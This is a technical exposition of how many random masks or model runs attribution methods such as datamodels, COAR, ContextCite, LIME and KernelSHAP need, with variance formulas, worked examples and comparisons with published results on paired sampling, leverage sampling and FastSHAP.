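A trained network is deterministic, so for COAR and ContextCite r(z) consists entirely of interactions. It looks random only because the masks choose the other units at random. Without interactions, v would be zero and n + 1 suitably chosen masks would recover every coefficient exactly, as four runs did for the three sentences about the bridge. Retraining adds real noise, so even additive effects would take many runs to measure.

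The difference matters when choosing the ablation fraction. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and 0.0475 at a = 0.05, so if v is the same, a 5% fraction needs about five times as many masks for the same coefficient variance. This is a reasonable guide for datamodels, provided that training noise makes up most of v and changes little with the fraction. Ilyas and colleagues trained more networks at the more extreme fractions: 600,000 with 25% of the CIFAR-10 images removed, 300,000 with 50%, 750,000 with 80% and 1.5 million with 90%. At each fraction, at least 150,000 networks were trained with any given image and at least 150,000 without it.

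For a deterministic model, some coefficients can instead need fewer masks at 5% than at 50%. A pairwise interaction contributes to v in proportion to a²(1 − a)². Dividing by a(1 − a) makes the variance of the coefficients of units outside the pair proportional to a(1 − a), so those coefficients need about a fifth as many masks at 5% as at 50%. The two units in the pair still need more masks at 5%, for the reason the OR pair illustrates.

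Training noise also raises the question of whether to train several networks on each subset and average them before fitting. Suppose a budget allows m training runs, interactions contribute variance B and training contributes variance σ². With k runs per subset, there are m/k subsets, and the variance of a coefficient is about

$$\frac{B+\sigma^2/k}{(m/k)\,a(1-a)}=\frac{kB+\sigma^2}{m\,a(1-a)}.$$

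This is smallest at k = 1, so a new subset is always at least as useful as a repeat. Averaging over many networks helps when testing a datamodel but wastes runs when fitting one.

### Random masks or one removal at a time

Suppose each run trains a network, the effects are additive and the noise variance is σ². If leave-one-out divides R runs equally among n removals, each estimated effect has variance of at least nσ²/R. Random masks at a = 0.5 give about 4σ²/R when R is much larger than n, because every run contributes to every coefficient. With 50,000 training images, leave-one-out needs at least 12,500 times as many runs as random masks for the same precision. Feldman and Zhang used random subsets for essentially this reason.

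For a deterministic model, this advantage disappears, because leave-one-out measures each single removal exactly. But when units interact, leave-one-out's predictions for random ablations have an error that more runs can't reduce. The regression's sampling error is large at first but shrinks as m grows, so the regression eventually becomes more accurate than leave-one-out. How soon this happens depends on how strongly the units interact.

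### The masks COAR used

To compare the formula with COAR's results, we need to convert squared errors to correlations. If the best linear surrogate has a correlation of ρ with the output, a least-squares fit to m masks has a correlation of about

$$\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,n/(m-n-1)}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 network has 2,306 filters. If ρ = 0.75, the formula gives 0.74 for 50,000 masks and 0.68 for 10,000. These figures are calculations, not published results. Shah and colleagues report that the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.65 when they used a fifth as many masks.

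The two drops are similar in size but start from different values. The main results for the same network give a correlation of 0.74 with 50,000 masks, and the choice of ρ = 0.75 matches that value, so only the prediction for 10,000 masks tests the formula. Starting from 0.70 instead implies a best correlation just under 0.72 and predicts 0.63 for 10,000 masks. With either starting value, the prediction for 10,000 masks is within about 0.03 of the measured value.

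Running the same calculation backwards estimates how well COAR would do with unlimited masks. The correlations reported below are for test masks with the same ablation fraction as those used in the fit.

| Model | Units | Masks | Reported correlation | Implied limit with unlimited masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
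| GPT-2, simple stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

These limits are rough, because they treat an average correlation as if every example had it and assume ordinary least squares with no penalty. Even so, Phi-2 has a higher implied limit than the ResNet-18, despite its lower reported correlation. Its low score may come mainly from having fewer than two masks per unit, even with ten weight vectors grouped into each unit. For the ResNet-18, interactions account for nearly all of the unexplained variance, so training the regression on more masks would barely improve the fit.

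Shah and colleagues also found that COAR still predicted random ablations better than leave-one-out with a tenth of the original masks on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 network, a tenth is 5,000 masks, about twice the 2,307 runs that leave-one-out takes. The coefficients from the smaller samples had a high cosine similarity with the original ones, though the similarity fell as the sample shrank.

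The ImageNet result is harder to explain because there were fewer masks (20,000) than unknown coefficients (22,720), so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every run exactly. The exact fit with the smallest coefficients would give a correlation of only about 0.24, assuming a limit of 0.73 and effects spread evenly over the filters, whereas leave-one-out scored 0.34. A well-chosen ridge penalty would raise the regression's correlation to about 0.44. The fit was therefore probably regularised in some way, perhaps because the solver works in small steps and stopped before reproducing every output. Anyone repeating the experiment with a standard least-squares routine could get a much worse result.

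### When only a few units matter

At ten masks per sentence, a 98-sentence document would need about 1,000 masks, but ContextCite used 32. This can work if most of the coefficients are close to zero, even if nobody knows in advance which ones.

Suppose that s of the n units each have coefficient w, the rest have no effect, and there are no interactions or noise. A simple way to find the relevant units is to compare the average output with and without each one. The relevant units make the output vary with variance s w² a(1 − a), so each difference of averages has variance of about s w²/m. For an irrelevant unit, the difference is pure error, and the largest of n such errors is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. A relevant unit stands out if

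$$w>\sqrt{2\ln n}\cdot w\sqrt{\frac{s}{m}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>2s\ln n.$$

LASSO also needs on the order of s log n masks in such cases. With two relevant sentences out of 98, the formula gives about 18 masks. Doubling the document's length would add fewer than three masks for LASSO but would double the number needed for ordinary least squares.

After finding that few sentences matter to a given statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared LASSO with ordinary least squares, using Llama-3-8B on news summaries and on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. They fitted both regressions to increasing numbers of masks and measured the root mean squared error on held-out masks. LASSO gave an accurate surrogate with only a few masks, and it needed fewer masks than least squares for the same accuracy.

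If LASSO correctly identifies two relevant sentences and its shrinkage does little harm, the estimated error added by fitting their coefficients to 32 masks is about 0.07v under the earlier formula. By the same formula, ordinary least squares with all 98 sentences would need roughly 1,500 masks to do as well.

Sparsity doesn't remove the need to average out noise. With residual variance v, the requirement becomes approximately

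$$m>2\ln n\left(s+\frac{v}{w^2a(1-a)}\right).$$

Suppose a training image raises the margin by 0.02 and the noise variance is 1. Finding that image among 50,000 takes more than 200,000 networks at a = 0.5, even if very few other images matter. A sentence that changes the log-odds by several units is much easier to detect.

LASSO is also a poor choice when many units have small effects. If every sentence of an article contributes slightly to a summary, 32 masks are too few to distinguish those contributions from chance, and LASSO will set most of their coefficients to zero. A short list of nonzero coefficients is weak evidence that the model used only those sentences, because using few masks can also produce a short list.

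### The datamodels curve

Ilyas and colleagues plotted the average squared error of datamodels for the CIFAR-10 test images against the number of networks used to fit them, up to 300,000. They compared this error with the noise floor, the error that training noise alone would leave. The error levelled off only with many more networks than studies of training-data influence usually train, which is often fewer than the number of training examples.

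They also separated the effects of the number of networks, the recorded output and the regression method. The first three rows of the table use Feldman and Zhang's differences of averages. AUC, in the last column, is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a network that classified the test image correctly than to one that didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Networks | Recorded output | Rank correlation | Squared error | AUC |
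|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Correct or not | 0.028 | – | 0.529 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Correct or not | 0.053 | – | 0.555 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 2.052 | 0.653 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 1.382 | 0.724 |

Using four times as many networks almost doubled the rank correlation, as expected when sampling error dominates the coefficients. Changing only the recorded output, from correctness to margins, raised the AUC from 0.555 to 0.653, which is direct evidence for using margins. LASSO then improved all three measures with the same number of networks.

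The rank correlations are averages over datamodels for individual images, so they aren't comparable with the pooled correlation of 0.99 from the main experiment.

A rough calculation connects these numbers to the formula. A difference of averages doesn't correct for the effects of the other images, so its variance depends on the total variance V of the margin instead of v. With 50,000 images, 100,000 networks and half the data removed, the errors in the coefficients add about V/2 to the squared error. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, the third row implies that V is about 1.55 and v about 1.28. A well-scaled surrogate with a correlation of 0.32 would then have a squared error of 1.39, close to the 1.382 reported for LASSO.

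These estimates also help explain why datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks without a penalty had a larger error than penalised ones fitted to 10,000. At six networks per training image, ordinary least squares adds 0.2v, which brings the total error to about 1.53. Predicting the image's average margin for every mask would give almost the same error, 1.55. A penalised fit starts close to that constant prediction, so even a little real signal from 10,000 networks is enough to improve on it.

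The other 290,000 networks were useful even without a penalty. By the same estimates, the unpenalised predictions would have a correlation of about 0.30 with the margins, nearly as high as LASSO's with 100,000 networks. Their squared error is large because noise spreads the coefficients too widely, and halving every coefficient would reduce it to about 1.41. For ranking subsets of the training data, omitting the penalty would do much less harm than the squared error suggests.

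Choosing the penalty takes data too. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues tried 100 penalty strengths, tested them on 50,000 held-out networks, and refitted the regression to all the networks using the best one. The masks for 300,000 networks took up about 60 gigabytes, and standard LASSO software either ran out of memory or didn't finish in a reasonable time, so the team wrote its own solver for graphics processors.

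### Why LIME's explanations can change between runs

LIME draws new masks each time it runs, so its coefficients vary with the random seed even when the model and the input stay the same. Consider an image with 100 super-pixels, the default 1,000 masks, and a residual standard deviation of 0.1 in the predicted probability. With half the super-pixels removed at random, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.007. If two super-pixels have true coefficients of 0.030 and 0.025, LIME will rank them in the wrong order in about three runs out of ten. Reducing this to one run in twenty would take almost 9,000 masks.

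Weighting the masks makes the problem worse, because masks with low weights contribute little information. For a long text at the default bandwidth of 0.25, LIME's 5,000 masks give about the same precision as 3,300 equally weighted ones. At a bandwidth of 0.1, they give the precision of only about 1,600. A narrower kernel therefore makes the explanation more local but less stable, unless the residual variance falls enough to compensate.

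One test for instability is to run LIME with several seeds and check how much each coefficient varies and how often the same units appear among the top K. Another, which needs no new model runs, is to resample the existing masks with replacement, refit the regression each time, and measure the same two things. Resampling works only if there are many more masks than units.

A user who cares mainly about the ranking can test the gap between the last unit included in the explanation and the first one left out. If the gap is less than about twice its standard error, the choice between those two units depends largely on chance. The user can then draw more masks until the gap is clear, or report the units as tied. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation reproducible but no more accurate.

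Passing these tests shows only that there are enough masks. Two users with different bandwidths could each get stable coefficients and still find opposite signs for the same one, as with the word "came" in the earlier example.

### Long inputs

Sparsity can reduce the number of masks, and so can larger units. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a coarse-to-fine method called MExGen. It first scores large pieces of the input, such as paragraphs, then splits only the most important ones into sentences, phrases and eventually words.

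Suppose a document has 20 paragraphs of five sentences, with 20 words in each sentence. At ten masks per unit, scoring all 2,000 words directly would take 20,000 runs. The coarse-to-fine method might proceed as follows:

1. Score the 20 paragraphs, using 200 runs.
2. Split the top two paragraphs into ten sentences and score these with the other 18 paragraphs, using 280 runs.
3. Split the top two sentences into 40 words and score these with the remaining eight sentences and 18 paragraphs, using 660 runs.

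The total is 1,140 runs, about 6% of the direct cost. The saving depends on the important words being concentrated in a few places.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted LIME in two ways to score the units. First, they set the number of masks to a multiple of the number of units, and suggest that five or ten per unit can work well. By the formula, five masks per unit add about 25% to the lowest possible squared error, and ten add about 11%. Second, they let each mask remove only a few units, which keeps the altered inputs close to the original. MExGen can also use leave-one-out or a variant of SHAP instead of LIME.

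In tests on summarisation and question answering, the parts of the input that MExGen identified affected the output more than those identified by other methods, which included asking language models such as DeepSeek-V3 to explain their own answers.

Coarse-to-fine scoring can miss relevant text at the first step and never return to it. If one sentence in a paragraph raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the paragraph as a whole has no effect, so the method won't split it. The method can also miss two paragraphs that state the same fact, especially if each mask removes only a few paragraphs. Repeating the first step with masks that remove half the paragraphs would be a safeguard, and would take only 200 extra runs in the example.

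In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) claim that the number of masks their method uses grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, K. They set it to c log K, but in the configurations they tested, c usually grows in proportion to K. For 13 sentences, their best configuration uses about 35 masks if the logarithm is natural, compared with 13 for leave-one-out.

Picov and Goru tested the method on questions from HotpotQA, where annotators had marked the sentences that support each answer. For contexts of nine to eleven sentences, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for leave-one-out. The comparison favours their method because it used more masks than leave-one-out and they report its best configuration for each context length. The F1 score also measures agreement with the annotators, who may have marked sentences that the model didn't use.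 The method fits weighted least squares without a LASSO penalty, so the s log n argument doesn't support their claim either.

### Masks and costs compared

In the examples below, the number of masks per unit ranges from a third to more than a hundred. ContextCite, which relies on sparsity, has the lowest ratio. LIME has the highest on short texts, because its default number of masks doesn't depend on input length. KernelSHAP is not included because its unequal weights require a separate analysis.

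| Method and example | Units | Masks | Masks per unit | Cost of one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, image with 100 super-pixels | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | One forward pass |
| LIME, review with 35 distinct words | 35 | 5,000 | 143 | One forward pass |
| Datamodels, CIFAR-10, half removed | 50,000 | 300,000 | 6 | One training run, 17 seconds on an A100 |
| Datamodels, satellite photographs, half removed | 21,404 | 150,000 | 7 | One training run |
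| COAR, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 22 | One forward pass |
| COAR, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 | One forward pass |
| COAR, vision transformer on ImageNet | 82,944 | 200,000 | 2.4 | One forward pass |
| COAR, GPT-2 on simple stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 3.1 | One forward pass |
| COAR, Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 1.8 | One forward pass |
| ContextCite, Antarctica example | 98 | 32 | 0.33 | One forward pass |
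| MExGen's version of LIME | Varies by step | 5 or 10 times the units | 5 or 10 | One forward pass, or one generated response if only text is available |

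## Sampling schemes for Shapley regressions

KernelSHAP fits a linear regression that gives some masks more weight than others. Solving it exactly requires the model's output for every possible mask, so with more than about twenty units people use a sample of masks instead. In published tests, a simple change to the sampling rule reduced the number of masks needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about nine.

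### Drawing masks in proportion to the kernel

KernelSHAP chooses how many units to keep, s, with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then picks s of the n units at random. These draws follow the Shapley kernel, so the least-squares fit gives each one the same weight. Two more runs, one with every unit present and one with none, fix the intercept and the sum of the coefficients.

Nearly full and nearly empty masks are the most common draws. With ten units, 39% of the masks keep either one or nine. With 100 units, 59% keep at most ten or at least 90, though these are only a fifth of the possible sizes.

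### The original estimator and an unbiased one

The least-squares solution depends on two averages over the masks. The first is how often each pair of units appears together. The second is the average of each mask multiplied by the difference between its output and the output with no units. KernelSHAP estimates both from the sampled masks. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Ian Covert and Su-In Lee point out that the first average depends only on the drawing rule, so it can be calculated exactly without running the model. Their alternative estimator uses this exact value and estimates only the second average from the sample. It is provably unbiased, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of sampled masks.

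The original estimator is harder to analyse because it inverts a random matrix. Covert and Lee observed in experiments, but did not prove, that its variance also falls as 1/m. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) later proved this in *Shapley Values* and derived the constant. They also argue that the original estimator cannot be called unbiased, since there is always some chance that the sampled masks do not determine the coefficients.

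In practice, the original estimator is much more accurate than the unbiased one. Over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset, Covert and Lee found negligible bias in both estimators and far less variance in the original. Across four datasets, the unbiased estimator needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many masks as the original to reach the same error.

If the model is additive, for example, KernelSHAP recovers its coefficients exactly from n − 1 linearly independent masks, because the regression accounts for which other units were present. The unbiased estimator uses the expected number of times each pair of units appears together instead of the actual number, so any chance imbalance in the sample distorts the coefficients. More generally, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that,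 for large samples, KernelSHAP's error depends on the part of the output that the best linear surrogate doesn't fit, while the unbiased estimator's error depends on the whole output. Adding 100 to every output would leave the Shapley values unchanged but make the unbiased estimates much noisier.

### Deciding when to stop

Since the variance falls as 1/m, a user can work out during a run whether to continue. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard error among the coefficients is below a chosen fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest coefficient estimates. For the original estimator, they compute several separate estimates from small batches of masks, measure the variance across them, and scale it down to the full sample size to get the standard errors.

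The same quantities can be used to forecast how many masks are needed. If the largest standard error after 500 masks is 0.03 and the estimates range from −0.1 to 0.5, the ratio of error to range is 5%, so reaching t = 1% takes 25 times as many masks, or 12,500. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts were scattered and somewhat too high, but settled around the true number as the sample grew.

The rule works badly when all units matter about equally. The range is then mostly noise, and it shrinks along with the standard errors, so the ratio may never fall below 1%. An absolute tolerance, such as 0.01 in log-odds, avoids this problem.

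Some outputs are averages, for example over a whole dataset or over many values that could replace a missing feature. Covert and Lee found it much faster to pair each mask with one random example than to compute the full average for every mask. The regression averages out the randomness from both the masks and the examples.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

Covert and Lee's most useful change to the drawing rule is also the simplest. Whenever they draw a mask z, they also run its complement 1 − z, which keeps the units that z removes and removes those it keeps. With both in the regression, the coefficients depend on the two outputs only through their difference, f(z) − f(1 − z). For a pairwise interaction that difference is

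$$z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=z_i+z_j-1.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the mask, so a linear surrogate fits it without error.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that if no interaction involves more than two units, paired KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values as soon as the masks determine the coefficients. With ten units, nine suitable masks and their complements are enough, or 20 runs including the full and empty masks. They also propose testing whether interactions stop at pairs by checking that every such choice of masks gives the same coefficients. The test can give a false positive because interactions among four units can also cancel.

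Any output, as a function of the mask, is the sum of an *odd* part, which changes sign when the mask is replaced by its complement, and an *even* part, which stays the same. In the Fourier expansion, terms of odd degree make up the odd part and terms of even degree make up the even part. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that pairing each mask with its complement removes the even part from the regression. A linear fit to paired masks therefore gives the same Shapley values as a fit that also includes all pairwise interactions.

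### A case with ten units

Pairing uses two runs per draw, so a fair comparison holds the number of runs fixed. Let r(z) be the error of the surrogate whose coefficients are the exact Shapley values, and let

$$K=2\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right).$$

For m single masks, Mayer and Wüthrich's formula gives coefficient i a variance of about

$$\frac{K^2}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(z_i-\tfrac{|z|}{n}\right)^2 r(z)^2\right].$$

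For m/2 pairs, the variance is about

$$\frac{K^2}{2m}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(z_i-\tfrac{|z|}{n}\right)^2\bigl(r(z)-r(1-z)\bigr)^2\right].$$

The table applies these formulas to three outputs over ten units, with 200 masks in addition to the full and empty ones. Each output is 1 under the stated condition and 0 otherwise, and depends on only two or three units. The standard error for each output is for one of the units it depends on.

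| Output is 1 when | Shapley value | Standard error, 200 single masks | Standard error, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two units are present | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0 |
| All of three units are present | 0.33 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| At least two of three are present | 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.070 |

In the second row, r is −1/3 when one of the three units is present and −2/3 when two are. Pairing each mask with its complement partly cancels these errors and reduces the variance to a fifth. In the third row, r is −1/3 with one unit present and +1/3 with two, so it is purely odd. The complement then adds no new information, and pairing doubles the variance.

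Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the variance, but they compare n single masks with n pairs, which take twice as many runs. Covert and Lee hold the number of runs fixed. They show that a certain condition is true of every model, and infer from it that pairing always lowers the variance of each coefficient of the unbiased estimator. However, the condition concerns an intermediate average, before the sum constraint applies. Subtracting 1/2 from the output in the third row gives a counterexample to this inference, because each mask and its complement then contribute the same value.

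Real models seem much closer to the first two rows than to the third. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions from each dataset. The table below gives the number of model runs their estimators needed to reach the same error, relative to paired KernelSHAP.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, paired | KernelSHAP | Unbiased, paired | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1 | 12.7 | 129 | 381 |
| Bank marketing | 1 | 7.4 | 91 | 176 |
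| German credit | 1 | 13.7 | 422 | 17,437 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 1 | 2.5 | 40 | 90 |

The average saving for KernelSHAP was about ninefold. According to the variance formulas, pairing removes the even part's contribution to the variance and doubles the odd part's. A ninefold saving therefore means even interactions, probably mostly between pairs of features, caused about 94% of the variance without pairing.

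Pairing also helps the permutation method, an alternative to KernelSHAP that adds the units one at a time in a random order. The paired version then adds them again in the reverse order. Mayer and Wüthrich show that one such double pass gives exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two units. If the units fall into groups that don't interact with each other, it also gives each group the correct total, which paired KernelSHAP doesn't guarantee. But a double pass takes about 2n runs, while a KernelSHAP pair takes two. In their ten-unit example, the permutation method had lower variance than paired KernelSHAP for the same number of draws, but higher variance for the same number of runs.

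### Repeated masks

With few units, random sampling wastes draws on repeated masks. In the ten-unit case, 200 independent draws from the kernel cover only about 128 different masks. A deterministic model needs only one run per mask, but the usual procedure weights each mask by the number of times it was drawn. Two masks that each keep a single unit have the same kernel weight, yet one might be drawn twice and the other six times, which adds noise to the fit for no benefit.

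Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace the count with a fixed weight. If p is the chance of drawing a given mask and L is the total number of draws, *shapr* gives the weight as proportional to

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^L}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the sample includes the mask at least once. Dividing by it increases the weight of the few half-full masks in the sample to account for the many that the sample missed. Masks of the same size get the same weight.

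The SHAP library, the most widely used software for these methods, reduces repeated masks in another way. If the budget covers every mask of some size, the library runs them all and samples only from the remaining sizes. In experiments on tabular data, Olsen and Jullum found that their best procedure matched the accuracy of the library's version with 5% to 50% fewer masks. The *shapr* package uses their corrected weights.

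### Drawing every size equally often

A sampler can draw masks with probabilities that differ from their regression weights, as long as the fit corrects for the difference. It can therefore favor the most informative masks, as measured by leverage, which was introduced earlier as the influence of a data point on its own fitted value. A mask has high leverage if few others could replace the information it gives about some combination of coefficients. Sampling by leverage makes the regression unlikely to leave any combination of coefficients poorly determined.

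Calculating leverage normally requires going through all 2^n masks. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a formula that avoids this. In the full Shapley regression, a mask that keeps s units has leverage $1/\binom{n}{s}$. There are $\binom{n}{s}$ such masks, so the total leverage for each size is 1. Their LeverageSHAP method draws s uniformly from 1 to n − 1, picks s units at random, and weights the resulting mask in proportion to 1/(s(n − s)). It also pairs each mask with its complement and avoids repeats.

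KernelSHAP's emphasis on masks that keep very few or nearly all units is inefficient because these masks contain few contrasts between a kept and a removed unit. With 100 units, a mask that keeps one has 99 such contrasts, while a mask that keeps 50 has 2,500.

For the output that needs three units, the variance formulas imply that drawing sizes evenly reduces the total squared error of paired estimates by 13% with ten units and by 43% with 100. Musco and Witter measured a similar reduction on eight datasets, averaging about 50% relative to the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On a dataset on crime in US communities, with 101 features and ten masks per feature, the median squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.088 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.016 for the optimised version and 0.009 for LeverageSHAP. LeverageSHAP's error is 43% lower than the optimised version's, but such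 a close match with a calculation for a single interaction may be luck.

Pairing accounts for more of the gain than leverage sampling. Removing pairing from LeverageSHAP raised the error about fourfold or more at every sample size Musco and Witter tried. Avoiding repeated samples usually about halved the error when there were few features, but made little difference when there were many.

They also prove that, for a fixed probability of failure, on the order of n log n + n/ε masks are enough to produce coefficients whose weighted squared error over all masks is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. The resulting bound on the error in the Shapley values is proportional to εγ, where γ measures how much the linear fit misses relative to how much it explains. Their experiments confirm that stronger interactions worsen the estimates from every regression-based method.

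### When the variance formula is reliable

The formulas for the ten-unit case are approximations for large m, and a proof that they eventually become accurate doesn't show how accurate they are with a few thousand masks. Liu and colleagues work out how many masks are enough by splitting the estimation error into a leading part, whose variance falls exactly as 1/m, and a remainder. For the remainder to be negligible, m should be large compared with n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, or n log² n for LeverageSHAP.

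The result has several conditions:

- The model output is bounded.
- The leading squared error, added up over all n coefficients and multiplied by m, is of order n.
- The fit includes a small ridge penalty, so that it has a solution even when the sampled masks don't determine the coefficients.
- The draws are independent and unpaired.

The theorem leaves out constant factors. If they were 1 and the logarithms natural, 100 units would need about 45,000 masks for KernelSHAP and 2,100 for LeverageSHAP. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the gap between them may come partly from the method of proof. Musco and Witter got useful estimates for 101 features from about 1,000 masks with either paired method. When the condition is met, the formula reliably describes the error in the estimated Shapley values, but that error may still be large if the units interact strongly.

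### Subtracting a fitted model

The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the separate Shapley values, so for any function h of the mask,

$$\phi_i(f)=\phi_i(h)+\phi_i(f-h),$$

where φ_i(f) is unit i's Shapley value for the output f. If h resembles f and its Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, only the small difference f − h needs estimating from random masks. Decision trees are a common choice for h because fast exact algorithms exist for them. A poor h makes the result noisier but not biased, provided that the masks used to fit h are separate from those used to estimate the difference.

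Liu and colleagues show that KernelSHAP does this implicitly with a linear h. RegressionMSR, a method from 2025, does it explicitly and can use trees. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues with about 100 masks per unit, RegressionMSR was more accurate than LeverageSHAP on six of eight problems. On the other two, a cancer dataset with 30 features and a problem with 60 units, its mean squared error was about nine times and three times LeverageSHAP's, respectively. Using the fitted model's Shapley values without correcting for f − h was less accurate than RegressionMSR on all eight. Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, which adds selected odd interactions to the regression, had the best average rank.

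Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses a fifth of the budget for a first round of masks, finds from their outputs which mask sizes h predicts worst, and draws more masks of those sizes in the second round. On six real problems, it had the lowest error for most budgets up to 200 masks per unit. Its lead over RegressionMSR was small on three of the problems, where a linear h already explained most of the output.

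### Finding only the top few units

Someone who wants the three most important sentences doesn't need accurate values for all of them. In the earlier output that needs three units out of ten, each of the three has a Shapley value of 0.33 and the others have 0. With 100 pairs, the difference between a relevant and an irrelevant unit has a standard error of about 0.046, so the top three are already clear. Covert and Lee's stopping rule at t = 1% would ask for more than a hundred times as many draws. (With only ten units, running all 1,024 masks would be cheaper.)

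The most important comparison is between the last unit on the list and the first one left off. The standard error of the difference between their coefficients must be estimated from how much that difference varies across batches, because errors in two coefficients from the same regression are correlated.

If only a few pairs of units remain too close to rank, comparing them directly may be more efficient than drawing more samples from the kernel. To compare units i and j, we draw an integer t uniformly from 0 to n − 2 and choose t of the other units at random. We then run the model once with i added to them and once with j added. By the swap argument given earlier, the expected difference between the two outputs is exactly the difference between the two Shapley values. The additive effects of the other units cancel within each comparison. These runs give little information about any other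 pair, so the method suits a handful of borderline units.

### Precise values and wrong predictions

Better sampling brings the coefficients closer to the Shapley values, but the Shapley values themselves may predict the effect of a particular removal badly, as earlier examples showed. For both three-unit outputs in the table, the Shapley values predict a drop of 1/3 when one unit is removed. The true drop is 1 if all three units must be present and 0 if any two are enough.

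Paired runs do contain some of the missing information, in the sums that the regression discards. For each pair of masks, one can calculate

$$f(z)+f(1-z)-f(\text{all units})-f(\text{no units}).$$

This quantity is zero for an additive model. When interactions stop at pairs, it equals minus the sum of the interactions between units that the mask separates. Negative values therefore suggest units that depend on each other, and positive values suggest units that can replace each other. Computing it requires no further model runs. When the mask splits three units, it is −1 for an output that requires all three and +1 for an output that requires any one of them. But interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and purely odd interactions contribute nothing. For an output that requires at least two of three units, the quantity is zero for every mask, as it is for an additive model.

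## Reusing runs and avoiding a new regression for each prediction

Better sampling reduces the number of masks needed to explain one prediction, but explaining thousands of predictions may still require a new set of runs for each. If a method uses an amount of compute F once per model and a further amount c for each prediction, explaining N predictions takes F + cN. ContextCite needs almost no compute up front, but at least 32 forward passes per prediction. Datamodels require an enormous amount of compute up front, after which each prediction adds little. Raising F to lower c saves compute only if N is large enough.

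### Sharing retrained and ablated models

A network trained on part of the training set can classify any image, so one training run gives an output for every test image. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and used them to fit a datamodel for each of the 60,000 training and test images. Training took 17 seconds per network, or about 1,400 hours in total on one A100, which is 85 seconds per datamodel. They also published the networks' predictions, so other researchers can refit the regressions without training any networks. Fitting a datamodel for a new image would still require the networks.

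Images can share component masks too. The experimenter sets some filters to zero and runs the ablated network on a batch of images. This saves much less compute, because most of COAR's compute goes to forward passes, and each image still needs one per mask. Explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 50,000 masks takes 500 million forward passes whether or not the images share masks. Sharing does simplify the regression, because an ordinary least-squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the outputs. The weights depend only on the masks, so the experimenter can calculate them once and use them for every image.

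Runs that mask features or context can be shared only between different outputs for the same input. One pass through a classifier gives the scores of all its classes, and one pass over a fixed response gives the probability of every statement in it. Deleting the third sentence of one document reveals nothing about the third sentence of another. Even in a table, where the columns mean the same thing in every row, the model has to run again for each row.

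### Errors in common

When the regressions for two test images use the same runs, the errors in their coefficients are correlated. A network that happens to train badly will have low margins on many test images at once, and each regression will attribute part of that drop to the training images missing from that run. If the residuals for two test images have correlation ρ across runs, the errors in their coefficients for the same training image also have a correlation of about ρ.

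This matters when averaging over images. The variance of an average of N coefficients is

$$\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

times the variance of one. Suppose each coefficient has a standard error of 0.004. Averaging over 1,000 test images would reduce this to 0.00013 if the errors were independent, but only to about 0.0013 if ρ is 0.1. Adding more test images would barely help, whereas training more networks would.

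Correlated errors can also make two images look more alike than they are. Ilyas and colleagues cluster images by comparing their coefficients, and two images with similar errors will have somewhat similar coefficients even if they depend on different training data. To check for this, one can fit the first image's coefficients to half of the networks and the second's to the other half. But shared runs make it easier to measure the difference between two images' coefficients, because the common part of the error cancels.

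### FastSHAP: a network that outputs Shapley values

For feature masks, the alternative to sharing runs is to learn how the coefficients depend on the input. FastSHAP, from Jethani and colleagues, trains a second neural network, the explainer, to output all of an input's Shapley values in one forward pass. Its loss is the one that KernelSHAP minimises, averaged over many inputs x:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\bigl(f(x,z)-f(x,0)-\textstyle\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

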